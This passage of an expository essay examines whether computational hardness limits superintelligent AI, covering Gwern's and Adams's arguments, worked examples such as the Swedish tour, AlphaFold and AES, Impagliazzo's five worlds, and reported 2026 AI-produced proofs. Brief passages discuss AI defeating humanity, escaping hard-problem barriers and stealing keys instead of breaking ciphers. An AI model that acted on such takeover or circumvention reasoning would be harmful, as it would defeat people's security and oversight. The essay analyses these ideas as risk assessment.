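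5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. If any one of them is false, the argument fails, although that doesn't show that a superintelligence would be powerful.

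### Typical inputs and changed problems

The claim that most important tasks are intractable is based on their hardest inputs, which may never come up. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps to sort n items in the worst case, but usually only about n times the logarithm of n. For a million items, the worst case takes about a trillion steps and the usual case about 20 million. Programmers use Quicksort anyway, unless an attacker might feed it the worst case.

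The gap is much wider for SAT, which engineers routinely solve to check software and plan operations. Gwern cites a planning program from 2012 that turned a satellite-scheduling problem into a SAT problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. After the translation, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds.

The positions that make generalised chess hard are also unlike those in real games. Bläser and Czerner note that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved generalised chess EXP-complete, wrote that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions". Bläser and Czerner's own Go positions can be reached by legal play, but they are still elaborate constructions on boards of arbitrary size.

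Myhrvold listed chess and Go among AI's most impressive successes. Gwern thinks this refutes Myhrvold's argument, since both games have the same kind of hardness that was supposed to protect mathematics from AI. However, the hardness theorems are about perfect play on boards of any size, and no program that beats the best human players at chess or Go is known to play perfectly. Their success shows that a machine can be far better than people at a hard problem without solving it.

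An agent can also give up certainty. People used randomised tests for prime numbers long before anyone proved that the problem is in P. A standard test wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it does so in all of 50 independent runs is less than one in 10³⁰, far below the chance of a hardware fault.

Sometimes changing the surroundings removes the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, but it can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. In the planning model, adding these markings turns a partially observable world into one with a visible state, where planning takes only polynomial time.

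### Problems that stay hard

Critics can reply that inputs don't have to be strange to be hard. In one kind of random SAT problem, each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a stated position. A solution is easy to find when there are few conditions per switch, and a contradiction usually appears quickly when there are very many. But at around 4.27 conditions per switch, programs that must find a solution or prove that none exists struggle beyond several hundred switches. The satellite problem had millions of switches, but it also had regularities that a program could use, and random conditions have almost none.

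Some problems are hard even to approximate. If someone sets the switches at random, each three-switch condition fails one time in eight, so on average seven-eighths of the conditions hold. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this is NP-hard, even when some setting meets every condition. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh concedes that AI often copes with intractable problems with heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will face problems it can't solve well "even approximately".

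Walsh is right that such problems exist, but proofs that approximation is hard usually concern the worst case as well. Dagum and Luby themselves showed in 1997 that a randomised algorithm can approximate probabilities in a Bayesian network in polynomial time if the network contains no extreme probabilities. The light that came on with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ would violate this condition. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are nearly determined by others. Approximation is therefore more likely to work on a network linking diseases to symptoms that many patients don't have than on one that encodes a logic puzzle.

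Complexity keeps an AI weak at a task only if the task is hard on the inputs that actually arise, and approximate answers are either as hard to find as exact ones or of little use. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Slightly larger problems

The next claim in the argument is that the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Gwern objects that complexity classes leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. Specialised chips and careful programming can make the same algorithm run orders of magnitude faster. An agent can also acquire more computers, but Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing.

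This objection is strong for polynomial algorithms but weak for exponential ones. A million times more computing power lets a brute-force search handle only about 20 more yes-or-no choices, so the critics are right about searches of that kind.

However, the best agent may use a different algorithm from everyone else. If a new method takes 1.3^n steps instead of 2^n, it can handle about 2.6 times as many choices in the same number of steps. To get from 100 choices to 260 by adding computers, an agent would need 2¹⁶⁰ times as many. A superintelligence might be good at finding such methods, and the argument gives no reason to think that people have already found the best ones.

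The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more basic point in a passage that Gwern quotes. If P doesn't equal NP, that limits every classical digital computer and plausibly human brains too, so it doesn't explain any difference between people and machines. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. They wouldn't have to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Aaronson adds that even a proof that P equals NP wouldn't guarantee a robot uprising.

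Naam also objected that steeply rising difficulty would prevent a runaway increase in intelligence. Gwern replies that the increase needn't go on forever to matter, because it could stop well above the human level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that growth might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself if silicon chips or neural networks could no longer be improved. The complexity results above don't show where it would stop.

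### What a small advantage is worth

Even if an AI were only slightly better at each task, the rewards could be large. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Small advantages also accumulate. An investor who earns 6 per cent a year instead of 5 has about 60 per cent more money after 50 years. Gwern makes a similar point about brains, which seem to bring diminishing returns as they grow. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, and do not seem 113 times as intelligent by any obvious measure, yet they have transformed the planet. Diminishing returns in ability therefore don't have to mean small consequences. But language and accumulated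 culture explain much of humans' greater impact, so we can't infer from this comparison what a larger artificial mind would achieve.

These examples depend on competition or on gains that build on one another. If a factory's timetable is already within 1 per cent of the best possible, a better planner can save at most 1 per cent, and the saving doesn't grow unless the owner can reinvest it. The premise about small rewards is reasonable for a task like this, but false as a general rule.

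Limits on what one AI can do don't imply that AIs are weak collectively, because an AI can be copied. Producing a human Go champion takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the files and the hardware can copy a Go program. Gwern's clearest example is a computer emulation of a human brain, which would solve no problem that the original brain couldn't. Millions of cheap copies of it would still change society enormously.

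### Hardness instead of intelligence

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, puts the critics' case differently in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or calculate its limits, so arguments about what a superintelligence could do are exchanges of intuitions. Hardness is a property of a problem and constrains every solver, however clever, so a cryptographer trying to keep a message secret doesn't need a theory of how clever the attacker might be.

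Adams therefore proposes that people who want to restrain AI should build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also expects a superintelligence to run into hard problems everywhere, because people do. He admits he has no formula for turning cryptography into AI safety, but wants anyone who calls for extreme measures against AI to offer arguments as rigorous as those in complexity theory.

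His demand for precision is useful, and the claim that a superintelligence could do "anything" does not meet it. But there is more theory than he suggests. Legg and Hutter formally define intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, and people have proved theorems about this measure, though no machine can calculate it exactly. The contest against tens of thousands of experts is less formal but easier to apply.

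Adams's inference from cryptography to the rest of the world is weaker. Cryptographers choose problems they believe to be hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. Adams's examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, SAT and packing a bag with the most valuable items, but people solve useful cases of all three every day. If people and machines are surrounded by the same natural problems, as he says, Aaronson's point applies again, and we can't use the difficulty of those problems to predict which of the two will get further.

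### A tour of Sweden

The number of possible round trips through the 24,978 places in Sweden has about 99,000 digits. If each of the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe tested one round trip, they would cover all the round trips through only about 81 places. Helsgaun still found the shortest round trip for Sweden in March 2003.

His method starts with a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few of its links with others that make it shorter. It examines almost none of the possible tours and doesn't show whether the result is the shortest. To prove that the result was the shortest, the researchers needed a lower bound on the length of any tour. The usual way to get one is to drop some of the requirements for a valid tour. The best solution to this easier problem can't be longer than the shortest valid tour, and restoring the requirements step by step raises the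 bound.

Eurasia Review reports that the work took 85 computer-years. Divided evenly among 100,000 such computers, it would have taken about seven and a half hours. Long before the proof was complete, the researchers knew that the tour was within 0.01 per cent of the shortest. Gwern mentions similar results for larger cases: an exact solution for 85,900 places, and a world tour of 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum by 2007.

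Short tours are easier to find on a map because a detour through a third place is never shorter than going straight. For points on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. If the distances could be arbitrary numbers, even guaranteeing a tour at most a million times as long as the shortest would be NP-hard.

The Swedish tour is bad evidence that NP-hardness stops a machine from doing well. But it supports the critics in one respect, since Helsgaun's route was already optimal and a superintelligence could not have improved on it.

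### Folding proteins

Naam listed some kinds of protein folding among his examples of exponentially difficult problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In a standard simplified model, the chain lies on a grid, some links repel water, and the best fold puts as many of those links as possible next to one another. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

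AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching through the possible shapes or simulating the physics of folding. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures determined by experiment. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together are often in contact. In a blind test in 2020, the typical error in its predicted backbone positions was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. *Introductory Notes*, in the journal Dædalus, reports that AlphaFold's developers have released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

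This doesn't contradict the theorem. Evolution favours chains that fold reliably and quickly, so natural proteins are a very unusual selection from all possible chains. AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and we have no reason to expect it to solve a chain built to encode a SAT problem. Such a chain might not reach its lowest-energy shape in nature either, since physical processes can get stuck too.

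People could find the Swedish route with a good search method, but most of these structures were out of reach until a machine learned from data. Someone reasoning from NP-hardness in 2010 would have wrongly expected nearly every case that biologists cared about to remain intractable.

### Breaking a cipher

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone with the key can quickly unscramble it. The widely used cipher AES has keys of at least 128 bits, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A one-gigawatt data centre that could test a key with a single operation would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

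An approximate answer is useless here. The designers of AES built it so that changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, apparently at random. A key with 127 correct bits therefore produces nonsense, just as a completely wrong one does, and an attacker can't improve a guess step by step as Helsgaun improved his tour. Training on examples worked for proteins, but it doesn't help here because people choose keys at random and one key reveals nothing about the next. After more than two decades of public study, the best known general attack on the full cipher is only a few times faster than trying every key.

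Even the machine powered by the Sun's whole output would need about 3 × 10²² years to try every 256-bit key, at one erasure per key. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps on a quantum computer, which is still an enormous number. Nobody has proved that a much faster attack is impossible, but this is the critics' best example.

Even so, an attacker rarely has to break the cipher. In Gwern's account, the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency showed that the agency intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped cables that carried unencrypted data, stole keys and weakened software. Gwern concludes that how hard the underlying mathematics is often ranks among the least important factors in a system's security. A superintelligence that wanted to read a message would probably look for a way to steal the key.

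### Which tasks resemble which example

Delivery routes, factory timetables, staff rosters and chip layouts resemble the Swedish tour in that a nearly optimal answer is worth nearly as much as the best one, and a program can check whether each change is an improvement. How much a superintelligence could gain on such a task depends on how far current practice is from the optimum. That gap may be a fraction of a per cent for a large delivery firm and far more for an organisation that plans by hand.

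Diagnosing diseases, predicting the properties of materials and understanding speech are more like protein folding. Their worst cases may be intractable, but the cases that arise in nature or ordinary life share regularities that a machine can learn. Progress can be sudden, and it depends heavily on having the right data. Engineers can also choose what to build, so they can avoid designs whose behaviour they can't predict.

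Trading, negotiation and war are much like chess. Nobody plays any of them perfectly, so the outcome depends on which side has better heuristics and more resources.

Finding mathematical proofs is partly like predicting protein structures and partly like breaking ciphers. A proof with one false step may be worth nothing, and no method will find a proof of every provable statement in a practical amount of time. But the statements mathematicians care about are far from random, and they often come with special cases, analogies and partial results that guide the search. The new proofs from AI systems in 2026 suggest that this structure is often enough to make a proof findable.

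The tasks that resemble the cipher are mostly ones people designed to be hard, such as recovering a random key, forging a digital signature or predicting the output of a secure random-number generator. Greater intelligence may give an attacker almost no advantage on these tasks as long as the attacker has to solve the intended problem. Adams's proposal to build barriers out of hard problems could therefore work against a system that has no way around them, but very little of the ordinary work of science, business or government involves such problems.

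## Which limits are proved and which are only believed

Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, or that any problem in NP needs exponential time. Cryptographers and complexity theorists rely on conjectures instead. Some have survived decades of attempts to refute them, while others are working assumptions that some researchers always doubted. In late 2026, AI systems produced claimed proofs that overturn one well-known conjecture and establish limits that people had been unable to prove.

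### Limits with proofs

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that machines with more time can solve more problems. For example, some yes-or-no problems have an algorithm that takes about n³ steps but none that takes n². The proof adapts Turing's argument about halting. A program D reads the source code of another program, runs it on that code for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer if it finishes. Suppose a much faster program Q always gave the same answers as D. Given Q's code, D would have time to run Q to the end and give the opposite answer, so no such Q can exist.

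The same theorem shows that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. This is why the hardness of generalised chess without a move limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. But the theorem doesn't show whether NP also contains such problems. P lies within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within EXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of these classes must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Nobody has even proved that solving SAT on an ordinary computer with plenty of memory takes much longer than reading the input.

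Quantum search also has a proven limit. In the 1990s, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani showed that a quantum computer needs about √N look-ups to find one marked item among N, or about a million look-ups for a trillion items. No method can therefore do much better than Grover's algorithm. A quantum computer can spread a look-up over all N items at once, but each item then has an amplitude (a weight whose square is a probability) of only 1/√N. The marked item therefore changes the machine's state by only about 1/√N per look-up, and it takes about √N look-ups for these changes to add up to a reliable answer.

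This proof assumes that the machine can only test items. In a SAT problem, the machine can also analyze the conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster quantum algorithm for SAT.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how the open questions turn out. The worlds differ in whether hard problems are common and whether anyone can use them. The important difference is whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

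| World | What is true there | What a very capable reasoner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | Find almost any answer that it could check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard only in rare cases | Solve nearly every case that comes up |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Break ciphers, but get stuck on many other problems |
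| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Break public-key encryption, but not good secret-key ciphers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is secure | Break neither kind if people design and use them well |

In Algorithmica, if the algorithms were fast in practice, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. It could also find the shortest program that produces a given set of data within a fixed number of steps, a practical method related to Solomonoff induction. Heuristica would be almost the same in practice, because finding a hard problem would take about as long as solving it.

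Prediction would be easy in Pessiland, where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, a machine could predict the typical output of any fast random process about as well as possible. Such a machine might learn very well from data and still fail to find a good plan or design.

In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, people can create problems whose answers they know but no machine can find. Adams's proposal to restrain AI with hard problems can work only if we live in one of these two worlds. Cryptomania adds public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, and most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live there. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out little more than Algorithmica, so it wouldn't show that any cipher is safe.

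Gasarch has polled researchers about P and NP three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought the two classes differ and 9 thought they are equal. The share who expected a difference rose to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019, when it was 99 per cent among the respondents Gasarch counted as experts. These polls are good evidence of what specialists believe, but they don't prove that the classes differ. Most specialists also accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

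### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the form of SAT with three switches in each condition. If an algorithm tries every setting, each extra switch doubles the work. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that lowers this factor from 2 to about 1.62. The best method without randomness used for comparison in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowers it to about 1.33.

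In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this factor can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, is that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. ETH is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, since 3-SAT could need more than polynomial time without needing exponential time. But it doesn't imply that an algorithm must try nearly every possible answer, which is how AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* describes it. With 100 switches, a factor of 1.33 already reduces the work from about 10³⁰ steps to a few trillion.

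OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Both companies date their proofs to 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The algorithms in both proofs count all the solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether one exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant.

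For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is what refuting ETH requires. But as a fraction of n, it shrinks extremely slowly. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant is 1, the exponent is still about 97 per cent of n for a million switches and falls to 13 per cent only at around 2^10,000 switches. The real constant makes the exponent larger.

Majdoddin explains where this slow improvement comes from in Anthropic's algorithm. The algorithm divides the conditions into groups and considers the switch settings that each group allows. Settings from different groups fit together only if they agree on the switches that the groups share. The algorithm rewrites these checks for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation than the original. It then merges groups and repeats the process. Each extra level divides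 the exponent by about 1.4 but squares the number of groups required. Halving the exponent takes two extra levels, which would increase the number of groups from a thousand to a trillion.

### How far people have checked the refutation

Both companies released proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary mathematical prose. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute ETH. Lean can rule out a gap in the formal argument, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

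Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they warned that their involvement shouldn't count as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and fund a conference. The review appears unfinished, as Eurasia Review still described the results as claims on 3 December.

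Even so, the refutation is probably correct. Two companies found it separately and checked it formally, and Cook reports that Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. Brunner and colleagues, who specialise in proving problems hard, treat ETH as false. Others are more careful, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes both papers as claiming to refute it.

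### Where the new algorithms would start to win

According to Anthropic's paper, one of its bounds beats trying every setting only when a problem has more than about 2^8,000 conditions. Majdoddin compares the same algorithm with the best existing methods. If a problem has as many conditions as switches, the algorithm beats them only above about 2^33,858 of each, or 10^10,192. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold is around 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion switches. For problems with fewer than about 2 to the power of 10.9 billion switches, OpenAI's main algorithm just tries every setting.

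Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, so nobody could write down a problem of these sizes. Majdoddin improved the first threshold to about 2^420 conditions, or 10^126, which is still far too many. The preprint also contains a proof that no algorithm built in the same general way can gain on 3-SAT as a whole below about 2^6,000 switches. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Claude, and it needs checking too, though a separate calculation by Tulsyan, another researcher, also gave 2^33,858.

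Williams told AFP that the refutation opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in an enormous variety of situations. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. If Majdoddin's figures are correct, Impagliazzo is right about these algorithms, and the gains Williams described depend on someone finding a substantially different one.

### What replaces the hypothesis

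Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithms. Daniel Lokshtanov, quoted in NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, estimated that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

Brunner and colleagues argue that much of this work needs only a small correction. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, and the same holds if 0.99 is replaced by any other fixed number below 1. The new algorithms don't violate this, because their exponent exceeds n^0.99 once n is large enough.

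For example, under ETH, no exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem on a flat map can have an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent still can't be as small as n^0.49, and the difference wouldn't matter in practice. But some finer results don't follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because it is too weak to separate an exponent of n from one of n log n.

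*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* lists problems that would have subexponential algorithms as a result of the refutation, including vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The same doesn't clearly follow if the chosen points must also be connected to one another. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the subexponential running time to every program that would run quickly if it could guess correctly at each step.

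None of this settles P versus NP. For P to equal NP, 3-SAT would need an algorithm whose number of steps is 2 raised to only a constant times log n. For a million switches, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about 2^60, while the new algorithms need around 2^970,000 even if the hidden constant is 1. ETH would have implied that P and NP differ, so its refutation removes one possible route to proving that they do, but all five of Impagliazzo's worlds are compatible with ETH being false. Brunner and colleagues have already listed weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also false.

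### Why ciphers survived, and one that didn't do so well

An attacker could in principle turn the search for an AES key into a 3-SAT problem. But although the key has only 128 bits, describing the cipher's internal steps takes thousands of true-or-false variables. An algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to 97 per cent of the number of variables would take much longer than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The security of AES doesn't depend on ETH, because a cipher needs typical keys to be hard to find at the sizes people use, while ETH is about the hardest inputs as they grow without limit.

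A mathematical advance can weaken a particular cryptographic scheme without disproving any general conjecture about hardness. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in this lattice that nobody had exploited before. The attack still takes exponential time, so it is consistent with the general conjectures, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security, which removes many of the reasons for choosing the scheme.

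Another Anthropic claim caused more alarm with less reason. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three researchers who had seen an unpublished paper confirmed a theoretical quantum attack on lattice-based encryption. The attack needs at least 2^1,000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a fairly simple change to the encryption would block it. The researchers spoke anonymously, and only the small group with access could check the paper at the time.

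For a reasoner trying to break a particular system, the amount of computation needed at realistic input sizes matters much more than whether the running time is exponential.

### New claims that limits exist

AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of hardness, which people have usually found more difficult to obtain than fast algorithms. Describing a fast algorithm and showing that it works proves that one exists, but a proof of hardness has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

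On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VNP, a class of polynomials that includes the permanent, is wider than the class VP. VP contains the polynomials that a machine can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, so for this table it is ad − bc. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, and a computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 table in tens of thousands of operations. Calculating the permanent of a table that size from its definition means adding up about 2.7 × 10³² products.

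Claude's proof is meant to show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no shortcut of this kind makes it easy. If the proof is correct, VP and VNP differ. Earlier results covered only restricted methods. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) reports that Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a comparable result for calculations that alternate additions and multiplications in restricted patterns.

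According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper is about 70 pages and comes with some 73,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepted the proof, but no professional mathematician had independently checked the paper when kv.by reported on it. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits and choose what to do next.

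The proof would also not rule out good estimates. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda announced a randomised algorithm that estimates the permanent of any table without negative entries to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. A superintelligence might therefore be able to estimate a large permanent closely enough for most purposes, even if it couldn't calculate the exact value.

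Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a limit on quantum computers in 2009. Quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, such as finding the hidden repeating pattern used to break RSA encryption. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that such large advantages require some pattern in the input. If the conjecture is true, then for most random inputs an ordinary computer could closely estimate the chance that a quantum algorithm would answer yes, using only polynomially more look-ups of the input than the quantum algorithm uses.

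The conjecture is about polynomials because this chance is a polynomial in the input's bits, and its degree is low if the algorithm makes few look-ups. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably between inputs, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, move on to the next, and continue until the remaining bits hardly mattered. A proof would mean that a superintelligence couldn't gain an exponential advantage in look-ups on typical patternless inputs by using quantum hardware. Like the limit on quantum search, this limit wouldn't cover every way of saving time.

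### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is the main operation in training and running neural networks. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

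By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so the exponent can't be below 2, and many hoped to get arbitrarily close to 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers.

This claim has had more outside scrutiny than most. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reworks the proof and extends it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives another version and shows that no combination of the proof's ingredients can lower the exponent further. The proof doesn't provide a practical method, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which a new method would be competitive.

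On 24 November OpenAI published a second proof, according to which 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. Any exact method built from the four arithmetic operations would need at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it used. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the argument is that a lower exponent would make it possible to compress networks that check lists for repeated items below a known lower bound on their size.

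Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Kasanmascheff also reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is exactly 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

OpenAI's lower bound has much less support than its upper bound. The Lean version covers only methods without division, and OpenAI had announced no independent check when it released the proof. The company withdrew three other papers in October because of a sign error. OpenAI makes a similar claim about the best possible speed of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It warns that all its mathematical manuscripts still need verification.

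If the lower bound is correct, it rules out a speed-up that many theorists thought possible. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the bound is about 3 million multiplications, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. So even with the exponent settled, much faster methods could still exist for matrices of the sizes that computers actually handle.

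## Logical uncertainty and why ordinary probability excludes it

Most specialists think that P and NP probably differ. The definitions of the two classes already determine whether they do, so "probably" expresses logical uncertainty. People often talk about mathematics this way, and it seems as natural as saying that it will probably rain. But the standard rules of probability don't allow anyone to be unsure of a mathematical claim that has a proof or a disproof.

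### One digit of pi

Probability theory has three basic rules. No claim has a probability below 0. A logical truth has a probability of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose that A implies B. The probability of B is the probability that A and B are both true plus the probability that B is true without A. The first of these equals the probability of A, because B is true whenever A is, so B is at least as probable as A.

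*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so within arithmetic every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the rules of probability must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner must be certain that it isn't, by the same argument. Assigning a probability of one in ten to a 7 therefore breaks the rules either way.

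The theory also can't describe someone learning the digit by calculating it. A reasoner who learns something new is supposed to replace the probability of each claim with its probability given the new information. A probability that starts at 0 or 1 never changes this way, so a reasoner who obeys the rules can't learn anything from a calculation.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

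*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if every theorem of a chosen set of axioms gets probability 1 and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that any coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of the consistent ways to label every sentence true or false.

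Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a coherent reasoner can still be unsure which of the many structures that fit the axioms of arithmetic is the real one. It can therefore doubt that the axioms are consistent, since they can't prove their own consistency, and revise its beliefs if it later accepts that they are. But the digits of pi are the same in all these structures, so the reasoner can't be unsure about those digits.

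No program can calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program C could estimate the probability of any sentence to any accuracy, a programmer could write a program D that uses C to estimate the probability of the sentence "D prints 1" to within 0.1. D prints 0 if the estimate is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Coherence requires the sentence to have probability 1 if D prints 1 and probability 0 if D prints 0, so C's estimate is off by at least one half in either case.

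D always stops, so a list of its steps gives a proof in arithmetic of what it prints. A coherent assignment must therefore give "D prints 1" a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Whatever D prints, C's estimate is on the wrong side of one half, so C can't exist.

Coherence is possible for simpler languages, but it can take a lot of computation. Take sentences about n on-off switches joined by "and", "or" and "not". If a program treats each switch as a fair coin, the probability of a sentence is the share of all possible switch settings that make it true, and calculating that share means counting those settings. The program could avoid the counting by picking one setting of all the switches and giving it probability 1. Its probabilities would be coherent, but it would assign probability 1 to some sentences without any reason to.

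### A number that is probably prime

People still assign useful probabilities to mathematical claims. Suppose a computer picks a random odd number with 200 digits. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime. For 200-digit numbers, ln N is about 460, and leaving out the even numbers doubles the share of primes to about 1 in 230.

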